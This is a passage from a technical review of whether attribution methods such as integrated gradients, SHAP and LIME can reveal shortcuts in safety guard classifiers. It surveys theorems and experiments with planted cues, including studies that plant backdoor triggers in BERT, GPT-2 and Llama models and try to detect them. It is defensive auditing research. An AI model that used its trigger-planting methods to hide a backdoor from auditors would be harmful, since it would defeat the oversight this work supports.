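For $x^2-x$ at $x=1$, $g$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 2, so the prediction holds for any step shorter than 1. Decreasing $x$ by exactly 1 returns the output to its starting value.

Without a limit on $\beta$, the safe distance can be arbitrarily short. This explains why *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) also reaches a negative result for gradients. The paper starts with all the models an auditor considers possible and keeps those that match the observed prediction. An explanation is informative if it further restricts what the remaining models could predict on a random sample of other inputs. Gradients never do this for the class of all differentiable functions, even if their size is limited, because a model's slope at one point doesn't further restrict its values even a tiny distance away. Gradients become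 informative once there is a limit on how quickly they can change.

Replacing one word with another moves the embedding by a fixed distance, and the gradient's prediction is reliable only if that distance is below $2|g|/\beta$. To check this, an auditor would need a value of $\beta$ for the guard model.

### How often it goes wrong

A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often an ordinary model behaves like $x^2-x$. Bilodeau and colleagues give an average-case result for a simple family of random polynomials, in which a complete and linear attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. The result requires a baseline under which the average of a power of the feature lies between one half and one, so it doesn't cover a baseline of zero. A similar calculation with a zero baseline gives a lower rate. If $f(x) = ax^2 + bx$, with $a$ and $b$ drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the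 slope at 1 is $2a+b$ and the IG score is $a+b$, and their signs differ in one case out of eight. Neither fraction is an error rate for real classifiers, because training doesn't pick coefficients at random.

The paper's experiments come closer to practice. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks per dataset, on tabular and image data, and tested attributions on 20 examples each. They report ROC curves, which plot sensitivity against the false-alarm rate as the auditor's threshold varies. Random guessing gives a diagonal line, and in some of the tests IG and SHAP did little better. So the failure also occurs in trained networks, not just in functions invented for a proof. But the curves don't give a single failure rate, and the datasets contain no text. The retraining only repeats the test, checking each attribution against its own network, so it doesn't establish whether the ten networks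 rely on the same features.

Two methods can perform very differently on text classifiers even when the theorem applies equally to both. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) tests attributions for three language models that classify film reviews. Its deletion test removes tokens according to their attribution scores, and lower results are better. SHAP averaged 0.032, IG 0.502 and the plain gradient 0.537. No one could have predicted the gap between SHAP and IG from the theorem. The gradient's advantage for small changes also doesn't seem to help when the change is the deletion of a whole word.

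### What "spurious" means in the theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues include identifying spurious features among their tasks, but their theorem covers only testing whether the network's output responds to a given feature. This is narrower than finding shortcuts because the test does not involve the label. Even if an attribution passed the test perfectly, an auditor would still have to decide whether the feature bears on harm.

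*Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the label but which a model can use to remove noise from another feature. For example, a guard might count words like "exploit". The count rises with harmful intent, but also with technical topics, which are equally common in harmful and harmless prompts. A good guard could correct for the topic by subtracting a count of neutral technical words. Those words are not associated with harm by themselves, yet the gradient, IG and SHAP all give them non-zero scores. The scores correctly reflect the model's use of these words, but an auditor who treated every highlighted word without a link to harm as a shortcut would remove a useful correction.

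### Text is discrete

The theorem concerns small changes to a number, but Bilodeau and colleagues remark that it would also hold for discrete inputs, such as the words of a prompt, if they are rich enough. Three values are enough for an example. Suppose a guard outputs 0.9 for a prompt that begins with "Write", 0.9 when a mask token replaces that word, and 0.2 when "Draft" replaces it. If only the first word varies, a complete attribution with the mask as its baseline gives "Write" a score of 0, although replacing it with "Draft" would reverse the verdict.

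Even when features can only be present or absent, combinations of them can make SHAP scores misleading. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) constructs yes-or-no classifiers in which an irrelevant feature has a non-zero SHAP score, and others in which a relevant feature scores zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) had already found functions where both problems occur at once. In these papers, a feature is relevant to a verdict if its value belongs to some minimal set of feature values that guarantees the verdict.

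For example, a guard might flag a prompt if it contains a harm cue or is not a question. For a harmful question, the harm cue alone guarantees the verdict, so grammatical form is irrelevant by the papers' definition. SHAP nevertheless gives the form a score of −0.125 if all four combinations of the two features are equally common in the baselines. Knowing only the form lowers the average output from 0.75 to 0.5, and once the harm cue is known, the form makes no difference, so SHAP averages −0.25 and 0. The score is misleading as an explanation of this verdict, but it is a valuable clue for an auditor looking for shortcuts, because the guard flags every harmless command. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proposes a similarity-based SHAP variant as a first step towards a fix, but leaves open whether misleading scores can still occur for Boolean classifiers.

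Transformers, the architecture behind BERT and most guard models, might seem exempt for a different reason. The construction with one function per feature needs additive models, and Leemann and colleagues prove that transformers can't represent these over sequences of varying length, apart from trivial cases. Attention computes a weighted average whose weights sum to 1. If a prompt consists of one word repeated, the average is the same for two copies as for ten, whereas an additive model would add the word's weight each time. The proof leaves out positional embeddings, which encode each token's position, but trained models that had them also gave almost constant outputs when "perfect" was repeated.

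This is little comfort to the auditor. The theorem may need another proof for such models, but a gap in a proof isn't a guarantee that attributions work. Leemann and colleagues in fact conclude that a single score per token is too little for a transformer. Their alternative gives each token $t$ a value $v(t)$, its effect on its own, and an importance $s(t)$, which sets its weight against the other tokens:

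$$F = \sum_i \frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}\,v(t_i)$$

When up to ten random tokens were removed from a sentence, this model predicted the classifier's output with up to 70 per cent less error than the next-best method.

### Guarantees for simpler models

Later theorems recover guarantees by restricting the model. Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider any method that is complete and linear and gives zero to features without effect. For a smooth model, they show that its attributions are

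$$\phi(x,f) = \nabla f(x)\odot(x-x') + \text{remainder}, \qquad \|\text{remainder}\| \le \frac{L\,d\,M}{2}$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies component by component, $M$ is the model's greatest curvature, $d$ is the number of inputs, and $L$ measures how strongly the method reacts to changes in the model. The bound assumes that every input lies between 0 and 1. If the model is nearly linear, $M$ is close to zero and all such methods nearly agree with the gradient times the distance from the baseline. In the example $x^2-x$, the first term is 1 and the remainder is −1, so the score is 0. The bound is probably too loose to use for a guard. A prompt of 40 tokens with 4,096 components each has $d = 163{,}840$, so the curvature would have to be tiny for the bound to be useful.

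A linear activation probe satisfies the condition exactly. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) studies probes that read the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separately trained network that decomposes a language model's activations into directions. For a linear probe, IG, SHAP and the gradient times the distance from the baseline all reduce to each feature's weight times that distance. They can differ when the probe has a non-linear layer. The agreement covers the numbers the probe reads but not the words in the input text, because the language model between the words and the probe is not linear.

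Günther and colleagues find a similar pattern for SHAP, which is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative if the depth is limited. More surprisingly, for such rich model classes, any finite number of explanations is as uninformative as one. That seems to rule out the pooled lists of suspect words in the previous section, but the criterion is strict and covers only what an auditor can exclude with certainty. They leave high-probability arguments and text to future work. They also consider explanations a useful heuristic for exploring data and debugging code, and looking for candidate shortcuts is much closer to debugging than to certifying a guard as safe.

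A low SHAP score can be enough to dismiss a feature if the auditor computes scores on the right data. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, give an example in which a feature's score is zero for every possible data point although the output depends on the feature. This can happen because SHAP evaluates the model on combinations of values that never occur together in the data, and the model's behaviour there can mask the dependence. They propose shuffling each column of the data separately and computing SHAP on the resulting mixtures. If a feature scores zero on all possible mixtures, the model doesn't need it, and a small average score puts a corresponding bound on how much the model depends on it. In a table of patients, a mixture might combine one person's age with another's blood pressure. In a set of prompts,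 it would take the first word from one prompt and the second from another, so the guarantee would depend on the classifier's behaviour on meaningless text.

### Why implementation invariance doesn't settle retraining

IG depends only on the function a network computes, so it gives identical attributions to networks whose outputs are equal for all inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property implementation invariance. It doesn't guarantee similar attributions for accurate networks trained on the same data, but *Signal or noise?*, a study of heart-trace classifiers, cites it as a reason to expect them when it finds only moderate agreement between random seeds. The property doesn't apply to the retrained toxicity classifiers in the first section either, because they didn't agree even on ordinary text.

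Two guards can agree on every prompt in the data and still receive different attributions. Let $x_1$ be 1 if a prompt opens with a command verb and $x_2$ be 1 if it lacks a question mark, and suppose the two always coincide in the training and test data. One guard computes $f = x_1$ and another computes $g = x_2$, so their verdicts match throughout the data. For a prompt with both features, IG from a zero baseline gives the first guard scores of 1 and 0 and the second guard scores of 0 and 1. Both attributions are correct. The guards' verdicts would differ on "Tell me how to reset my router?", which opens with a command verb but has a question mark.

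Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this into a general argument. If one network relies more on the verb and another more on the question mark, a ranking that is faithful to each network has to change between them. A ranking that stays the same must be wrong about one network or declare a tie. They call a ranking without ties "complete", which is unrelated to the completeness property of IG. They also misdescribe the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist, though IG has both, but their own argument doesn't depend on that mistake. It implies that when rankings differ between retrained guards, each may accurately show which of two forms of the same shortcut that guard relies on more.

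Agreement between attributions is ambiguous too. An auditor who compared only attributions could not distinguish the three models that scored 0.5, although each responds differently to a small change. Implementation invariance is also easy to satisfy. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* notes that SmoothGrad and SHAP both satisfy it. A method that ignored the network and scored every word by its length would satisfy it too.

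### Querying the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that auditors first define what they want to know and then evaluate the model repeatedly to find out. They report that this approach can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex. For a guard, the auditor would choose a cue, a set of acceptable edits to it and a size of change that matters, and then try edits at random.

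If a proportion $p$ of the acceptable edits would change the output by that much, $n$ independent tries find at least one of them with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.05$, 59 tries give a 95 per cent chance of detecting the effect. If none of the edits would change the output, the test never raises a false alarm. The result depends on the quality of the edits, but the theorem does not apply to this test because the auditor observes the model's behaviour near the prompt directly, instead of inferring it from a score that also depends on a distant baseline.

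Testing cues by editing the prompt takes separate queries for each cue, whereas IG scores every token at once, typically in about 50 forward and backward passes. Testing each token of a 40-token prompt with 59 edits takes 2,360 forward passes, and testing every pair of tokens, to catch cues that can substitute for each other, takes 46,020. Attribution could still save much of this work by suggesting which cues to test first, and testing a wrong suggestion would take only 59 queries.

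## Experiments with a planted shortcut

Attribution can save an auditor work only if it tends to highlight cues the network uses. Researchers can't measure how often it does this with an ordinary classifier, because they don't know which cues the classifier uses. Some researchers therefore plant a shortcut. They add an artificial cue to the training data, make it determine the label, confirm that the trained network relies on it, and check whether an attribution method ranks it first.

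Other ways of grading attributions have to assume the right answer. Bastings and colleagues note that earlier evaluations used stand-ins such as human reasoning or changes in the predicted probability, and reached different conclusions about which methods to recommend. Human highlights are a poor standard for finding shortcuts in particular, because people mark the words that ought to matter. A planted shortcut gives a controlled ground truth about what the model relies on, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out. The disagreements between methods can be extreme. In one film review, the gradient L2 norm gave the token "eastwood" the highest score of all, gradient times input gave it the lowest, and IG gave it a middling one. A developer could not tell from these scores whether the classifier relied on people's names.

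### How the test works

The protocol of Bastings and colleagues has five main steps once the researcher has chosen a type of cue:

1. Copy some examples from a real dataset, insert the cue tokens at random positions and set each label to whatever the cue dictates, regardless of the text. Add these to the original data, which makes the dataset 20 per cent larger.
2. Build a separate test set in which every example contains the cue and has the label it dictates.
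3. Train one network on the mixed data and another of the same architecture on the original data.
4. Confirm that the first network scores close to 100 per cent on the cue test set and the second about 50 per cent.
5. Compute attributions for the first network on the cue test set, sort the tokens by score and see how near the top the cue is.

The fourth step needs both networks because a score of 100 per cent from the first would prove little if the remaining words also predicted the label. The second network's 50 per cent shows that they don't. The networks trained on mixed data scored at least 99.7 per cent on the cue tests, and the others scored 50 per cent. The planted shortcut lowered accuracy on the ordinary test sets by an average of 0.6 points at most, so those tests would hardly have revealed it. Bastings and colleagues also tried test sets in which the cue always contradicted the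 original label, so a network had to ignore the rest of the text to follow the cue. The attribution results were very similar.

The researchers planted three types of cue. In the single-token type, the made-up token "#0" indicates label 0 and "#1" indicates label 1. In the token-in-context type, these tokens determine the label only if a third token appears somewhere in the text. In the ordered-pair type, both tokens are present and the label depends on which comes first. Two of the researchers, Filippova and Ebert (2022), illustrate the ordered pair in a blog post with the sentence "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie", which gets label 0 because "zeroa" comes before "onea". If "onea" is missing, the sentence keeps its original positive label.

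A network could classify examples of the last two types correctly just by detecting any special token. To discourage this, the researchers also inserted single special tokens into some of the original examples without changing the labels, so that one token alone did not predict the label.

The texts came from three datasets. SST2 contains sentences from film reviews, each about 20 tokens long, and IMDB contains whole reviews about ten times as long. The third dataset, a set of Wikipedia comments, is the closest to a safety classifier's work. Annotators had labelled 9 per cent of the comments toxic. A single toxic phrase makes a comment toxic, while a film review's label depends on its overall sentiment. For each dataset and cue type, the researchers trained BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes a text word by word.

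Two measures describe how well a method did. Precision looks at the top $k$ tokens, where $k$ is the number of tokens in the cue, and averages the share that belong to the cue over the test set $D$:

$$p@k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{|\text{top}_k(x)\cap\text{cue}(x)|}{k}$$

Mean rank is how far down the list the auditor has to read, on average, to see every cue token. The best possible value is 1 for a single token and 2 for the other types.

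### Results on toxicity comments

The table gives precision on the toxicity comments, with mean rank in brackets. The IG rows use logits. LIME hides random sets of tokens, here 3,000 times per text, and fits a linear model to the resulting changes in the output.

| Network and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient L2 norm | 0.99 (1) | 0.99 (2) | 1.00 (2) |
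| BERT, IG, zero baseline | 0.41 (33) | 0.43 (88) | 0.47 (69) |
| BERT, IG, mask baseline | 0.69 (4) | 0.50 (63) | 0.47 (40) |
| BERT, LIME | 1.00 (1) | 0.59 (77) | 0.78 (21) |
| LSTM, gradient L2 norm | 0.37 (2) | 0.54 (26) | 0.56 (13) |
| LSTM, IG, zero baseline | 1.00 (1) | 0.95 (3) | 0.95 (3) |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 (1) | 0.85 (8) | 0.66 (33) |

For BERT, the simplest method is almost perfect, while IG from a zero baseline misses a lone nonsense token in more than half the comments. For the LSTM, IG from a zero baseline does better than the simplest method. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy because of its residual connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer unchanged, but they didn't test this.

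Precision alone can make a method look worse than it is. The gradient norm put the LSTM's single token first in only 37 per cent of comments, but the token's mean rank was 2, so a reader of the top few tokens would usually have seen it. IG from a zero baseline had a similar precision with BERT, 0.41, but a mean rank of 33. For the two-token cues, a precision near 0.5 with a high mean rank usually means that the method ranked one token near the top and the other far down, as LIME did with BERT and the token in context. Finding one of the two tokens may still be enough for an auditor who then edits the prompt, though removing that token would have a visible effect only in texts that also contain the other.

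*Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) reports a similar result for BERT. With planted phrases such as "james bond", nearly all the saliency fell on one pivot token. This may well have described the network correctly, because a network can rely on just one word of a phrase if the words always appear together in training. Bastings and colleagues scattered their tokens to prevent this.

IG's poor results with BERT may be partly due to the sign of its scores. On the short SST2 sentences, IG from a zero baseline ranked the single token first 29 per cent of the time, with a mean rank of 16. In the remaining sentences, the token's average rank must therefore have been about 22, which is at or near the bottom of sentences this short. One would expect this if IG often gave the token a large score with the wrong sign. A gradient norm has no sign, so it avoids this problem. Sorting by absolute value might have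 improved many of the IG results.

### What the settings changed

No baseline for IG was best in every test, and for BERT the choice made a large difference. Replacing the zero vectors with mask tokens raised BERT's precision for single tokens from 0.41 to 0.69 on the toxicity comments, from 0.29 to 0.71 on SST2 and from 0.59 to 0.99 on IMDB, but made no difference for ordered pairs in the toxicity comments. For single tokens, a baseline of padding tokens did better than mask tokens on SST2 (0.79) but worse than zero vectors on the toxicity comments (0.36). For the LSTM, the zero baseline was best on the toxicity comments, and a baseline of "unknown word" tokens lowered the precision for ordered pairs from 0.95 to 0.78.

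Explaining the probability instead of the logit lowered the 0.69 to 0.27. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 improved precision for tokens in context when IG used probabilities and a mask baseline (from 0.37 to 0.48 on SST2 and from 0.34 to 0.47 on IMDB), but changed almost nothing else. The main failures therefore don't come from a coarse approximation of the integral.

The way the method reduced a token's gradient to one number affected the results more than any refinement of the gradient. With BERT, the L1 and L2 norms worked equally well. Averaging the gradient's components gave a precision of only 0.41 to 0.46 on the toxicity comments. Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who had used similar averages, found single planted tokens in SST2 only 12 to 13 per cent of the time, which Bastings and colleagues attribute to the averaging. LIME's precision depended on how many samples with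 hidden tokens it used. With BERT and single toxicity tokens, it was 0.67 with 100 samples, 0.98 with 1,000 and 1.00 with 3,000.

Precision also depended on text length and cue type. Even the precision of gradient norm with BERT fell to 0.87 for token-in-context cues in the long IMDB reviews. With the LSTM, gradient times input found every single-token cue, but its precision dropped to 0.35 for token-in-context cues in IMDB, so a method that passes the easiest test may fail a slightly harder one.

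Bastings and colleagues recommend the gradient L2 norm for checking BERT classifiers for simple token combinations. For other classifiers, they suggest repeating the protocol with the type of shortcut the developer suspects. This is sensible because a developer who tries several settings on an unknown shortcut can't tell which of the conflicting results is right. But the protocol doesn't help much with a rule such as "commands are harmful". All three planted types consist of particular tokens, and Bastings and colleagues doubt that people could spot even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlights.

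### One checkpoint and one run

Bastings and colleagues state that all these figures come from a single checkpoint and a single run. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much retraining with another seed would change a precision of 0.69.

The design also can't show whether attribution identifies network-specific features. The modified examples make up a sixth of the mixed training data, and the cue always determines their label. This nearly guarantees that the networks share the planted feature, and every network trained on such data did learn it. A test for network-specific features would need a cue weak enough that only some networks learn it, depending on the seed. The researcher would measure each network's reliance on the cue by inserting it, then check whether the attributions separate the networks that use it from those that don't.

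BERT and the LSTM both relied on the single token planted in the toxicity comments, with almost perfect accuracy on the cue test. Yet the gradient norm ranked the token first in 99 per cent of comments for BERT and 37 per cent for the LSTM. Someone who compared only the two networks' attributions could conclude that the token mattered much more to BERT, when the difference came from how well the method suited each architecture.

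Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, fine-tuned two small relatives of BERT with three seeds each. In 80 per cent of training examples, a planted marker token at the start gave away the label. Dhayalkar tracked the share of gradient-times-input attribution that fell on the marker after each of five passes through the data. The share peaked around the third pass, while accuracy on marker-free validation data stayed high. But the curves show only one representative seed. Dhayalkar also treats the attribution as evidence that the models relied on the marker, but the study can't show that the attribution was right because it has no test in which only the marker predicts the label.

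In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) trained convolutional networks from five random starting points to recognise shapes. With uninformative backgrounds, 95 per cent of the IG attribution fell on the shape. This dropped to 53 per cent when the background correlated with the label. The standard deviation in the second case was large (0.215), so some networks may have used the background much more than others. The reported figures don't include a separate measure of each network's reliance on the background that could confirm this.

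### Actor names in film reviews

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted actors' names, which are closer to a natural shortcut than a nonsense token that always determines the label. Their dataset, ActorCorr, consists of two-sentence extracts from IMDB reviews in which software has located the actors' names so that others can replace them. One name appears only in positive training reviews and another only in negative ones. The choice was arbitrary. In one pair, Morgan Freeman was the positive actor and Adam Sandler the negative one.

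The network was GPT-2, a decoder model, which processes text from left to right, as most guard models do. The prompt asked for "A" (negative) or "B" (positive), and the researchers compared the logits of these two tokens. They trained the network on 24,862 reviews, of which 72 (0.3 per cent) contained a planted name. They tested each of about 10,000 reviews three times, with its original name, the positive actor's name and the negative actor's name. The accuracies below are averages over four networks, each trained with a different pair of names.

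| True sentiment | Original name | Positive actor | Negative actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1% | 96.8% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 69.9% | 33.4% | 87.4% |

Accuracy fell by 33 points on average when the name contradicted the review. Networks trained with planted names in 1 per cent of reviews misclassified almost all reviews with a contradictory name. An imperfect shortcut also lowered accuracy, by 4 points when names appeared in 0.1 per cent of the training reviews and 80 per cent of those reviews were in the matching class.

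With names in 0.1 per cent of reviews, inserting the positive actor's name into negative reviews lowered accuracy by about 15 points in two of the four networks and by less than 1 point in the other two. A weak planted cue can therefore produce some networks that use it and some that don't, which a test for network-specific features needs. But the four networks had different names in their training data, which may explain the difference, and the study doesn't compare seeds trained on identical data.

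Eshuijs and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network responsible for the shortcut. Each layer of GPT-2 contains several attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP, a block that processes each token separately. The researchers ran the network on a review with a planted name and on the same review with a neutral name. They then repeated the first run, but replaced one component's activations with those from the second run. If this strongly changed the difference between the "A" and "B" logits, that component was part of the shortcut.

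A few heads in the last layers had the largest direct effect, mainly one in layer 11. They attended more to planted names than to neutral ones and pushed the output towards the associated label. The first MLP supplied much of the information they used. To test this, the researchers gave the network positive reviews with a neutral name but inserted the planted name's activations along this route. Accuracy fell from 83.1 to 72.1 per cent. The planted name itself lowered it to 63.5 per cent, so the route accounts for a little over half the effect. In networks trained with other names or frequencies, different heads had this role, but they were again in the last few layers.

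This mechanism is the basis for head-based token attribution (HTA). It selects the set $H$ of heads whose output changes the difference between the label logits by more than a threshold, and gives token $i$ the score

$$\text{HTA}_i = \sum_{(l,h)\in H} A^{l,h}_{T,i}\;\text{LD}\big(x_i^{l-1}\,W_{VO}^{l,h}\big)$$

Here $A^{l,h}_{T,i}$ is the attention from position $T$, where the network gives its answer, to token $i$ in head $h$ of layer $l$, and $x_i^{l-1}$ is the activation at token $i$ before that layer. The head applies the matrix $W_{VO}^{l,h}$ to what it copies, and LD is the resulting difference between the two label logits. The score is large if the head attends to a token and the information it copies from there raises one label's logit relative to the other's. Unlike IG, computing this score takes a single forward pass and no gradients.

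Eshuijs and colleagues compared HTA with IG and LIME on a harder task than ranking the cue first. They inserted the negative actor's name and then a neutral name into each of 1,000 positive reviews, and tested whether the name's absolute score distinguished the two. A method that highlights every actor's name would rank the planted cue highly in Bastings and colleagues' test but fail this one. HTA and LIME separated the two kinds of name better than IG at every shortcut frequency. They were about equal in AUROC, which measures how much the two sets of scores overlap, but HTA left a wider gap relative to the spread of the scores (Cohen's d). A wider gap makes it easier to choose a threshold without knowing the planted names.

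Switching off the selected heads was a check that didn't depend on the scores. It cut the average loss of accuracy from a contradictory name from 30 points to 6, and changed accuracy on reviews with their original names by less than 1 point. But accuracy on negative reviews was still 11 points lower with the positive actor than with the original name. Eshuijs and colleagues also warn that later heads can compensate for those switched off.

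On reviews without planted names, the number of strong sentiment words among the five highest-scoring words was 29 for both HTA and LIME, and 16 for IG. HTA also concentrated its scores on fewer tokens, with an entropy of 3.47, compared with 4.51 for LIME and 5.26 for IG. In one review, HTA gave its highest score to the "10" in "4/10", a natural shortcut to which LIME and IG gave very low scores.

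The comparison favours HTA somewhat, because the researchers designed it after seeing how GPT-2 processed actor names and then tested it on actor names. The comparison also covers only one version of IG, and the BERT results show how much the version can matter. HTA has a weakness that would affect guard models in particular. A decoder collects information about earlier words at later positions, so a full stop may hold information about a whole sentence. HTA would then highlight the full stop, and the auditor would still have to find out which words contributed.

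### Larger decoders and guard models

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of whether token attribution can find a cue planted in a guard model. The closest work is *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), which planted cues in language models trained to label prompts safe or unsafe, but looked for them by trying out candidate tokens instead of attributing the models' labels to tokens.

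IG did badly in a test on a general-purpose decoder. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to answer with one particular Chinese character whenever a prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". Their measure compares the attribution on this word with the positive attribution in the rest of the prompt, and higher scores are better. Removing each token in turn and recording the change in output scored 1.000. Sampled Shapley values, an approximation of SHAP, scored 0.669, LIME 0.367, KernelSHAP 0.135 and IG 0.040.

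Lee and colleagues used a white-space token as the baseline and suggest that IG failed because its straight-line path passes through artificial inputs. Liu and colleagues likewise conclude that IG can work when the path stays close to familiar inputs but performs poorly for large language models. Lee and colleagues didn't include the gradient L2 norm, the best method for BERT, in their text experiment, so these results don't show how well it would do on their task.

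Token removal's perfect score came from a version of the model that the researchers had trained so hard on the trigger that its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from about 50 per cent to 8. A more lightly trained version, which is a more realistic case for an auditor, kept its mathematical ability and still responded reliably to the trigger, but there token removal scored only 0.078 and IG −0.006. The five methods ranked in the same order, but none put much of the attribution on the word known to cause the response. The low scores may partly reflect the measure, which falls when many other tokens in a long prompt receive small positive scores.

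A planted cue can also test attributions to a model's internal features, which matter for activation probes. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied language models with harmless planted triggers, three-word Latin-sounding phrases that make the model continue an English text in French or German. They trained SAEs on the activations and looked for features that were active on the trigger but not on translation requests or ordinary text. They then tested whether these features controlled the behaviour by removing them from triggered prompts and adding them to clean ones.

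Features that detected a trigger well often had little effect on the model's output. At one layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, the best features for the French and German triggers both had an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of 0.946. Adding a feature to clean prompts produced French up to 95 per cent of the time, but German at most 7 per cent. Removing the candidate features lowered the rate of French by 38 points and of German by 2. Antoun and colleagues think German was harder to induce because the models had seen little of it in training. A probe that reads such features could recognise a cue almost perfectly through a feature that has little influence on the model's own output. Attribution would then correctly identify what the probe relies on, but would be misleading as an account of the language model's behaviour.

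## Tests with an unknown shortcut or none

Bastings and colleagues graded attribution methods on how highly they ranked a cue the researchers had planted. An auditor of a real safety classifier doesn't know the cue, and the classifier may not have learned a shortcut. A test closer to this situation has to count both misses, where a network relies on a cue that the attributions don't reveal, and false alarms, where the attributions point to a cue the network ignores. The main controlled studies of this kind use images, so some of their findings need separate tests on text.

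### A hospital tag that nobody mentions

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to judge bone development from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, they added an artificial signal (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the images of one class. To check whether a network relied on the signal, they added it to test images that the network had put in other classes. If more than 85 per cent of these images moved to the signal's class, they classed the network as spurious. They classed a network as normal only if fewer than 10 per cent moved for each of the three signals.

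They tested the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, IG and guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network. If a network relies on the tag, the ideal attribution map would highlight only the tag. The table shows how similar each method's maps for tagged images were to this ideal, on a scale where 1 means identical and unrelated images score close to 0.

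| Task and network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | IG | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands, ignores the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knees, relies on the tag | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knees, ignores the tag | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dogs, relies on the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, ignores the tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

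The maps for networks that ignored the tag were often nearly as close to the ideal map as those for networks that used it as a shortcut. With dogs, the plain gradient came closer for the networks that ignored the tag. An auditor who saw such a map could not tell which kind of network had produced it. A test that used only networks with a shortcut would miss this problem and make the methods look fairly good. The similarity measure may exaggerate the problem somewhat, because the ideal map is blank outside the tag and any mostly blank map will resemble it.

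False alarms matter because most candidate cues are probably not shortcuts. Suppose 10 of 100 candidates are real shortcuts, and a method flags 80 per cent of those and 40 per cent of the others. It would flag 8 shortcuts and 36 other cues, so fewer than one in five flagged cues would be a shortcut. Testing all 44 with 59 edits each would take 2,596 queries, compared with 5,900 for all 100 candidates. The method would still save the auditor work, but only if the auditor treats its output as a list of cues to test.

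The blur was much harder to find. Even on blurred images, the maps for networks that relied on the blur had a similarity to the ideal of only 0.13 to 0.35.

To represent an auditor who doesn't know the signal, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps from spurious and normal networks on images without the signal. High similarity would mean that nothing in the maps could alert the auditor. They conclude that the methods fail this test, but the numbers fit that conclusion poorly. For the tag, the similarity was 0.64 to 0.75 with guided backpropagation but only 0.32 to 0.42 with the other three methods, which is weak by the paper's rule of thumb. The maps therefore differed, but the difference would be of little use to an auditor, who has no normal network for comparison and cannot see a tag highlighted in an image that doesn't contain one. It is also unclear how much of the difference came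 from the shortcut, since the paper doesn't report the similarity between two normal networks with different seeds.

An auditor with access to the training data has a better chance of finding the cue, because some of those examples must contain it. Pooling attributions over the whole training set could reveal the cue, but it would also produce false alarms.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned only some participants about possible spurious signals. Participants saw either only the network's predictions or one of three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad maps; TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user specifies; or a ranking of the training images that most influenced the result.

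Without a warning, the median rating for the spurious network was 4 among people who saw only predictions and 3 in every group that saw explanations. SmoothGrad users gave the normal network a median of 4, so the maps did lower their confidence in the spurious one. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and the paper doesn't count it as a rejection. With a warning, the median for the spurious network was still 3 among SmoothGrad users, and only TCAV users gave it a 2. About half the participants had little or no familiarity with machine learning, so specialists might do better.

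A more recent test on audio classifiers had better results. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted five correlations in the training data and looked for concepts that recurred across the explanations. The classifiers learned four of the five as shortcuts. The method described three of these clearly and the fourth only vaguely, as a continuous sound when the real cue was wind. It raised no false alarms for classifiers without a shortcut. Five correlations are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, but the result suggests that looking for patterns across many examples may work better than judging one map at a time.

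### A watermark in three training sets

In one of the best-known successes of attribution, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) highlighted a photographer's watermark for a network that distinguished horses from cars. The watermark was more common in one class than in the other, and researchers took the result as evidence that attribution can reveal shortcuts. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LRP would have highlighted the watermark anyway.

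They used 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs to make three versions of a dataset. In the confounded version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats. In the balanced version it appeared on half of each, and in the third it didn't appear. For each version they trained convolutional networks with five data splits and five random starting points. The networks trained on confounded data learned the shortcut. Their AUROC was 92 per cent on confounded test images but 79 per cent on balanced ones. Networks trained on balanced data scored about 89 per cent on every test set.

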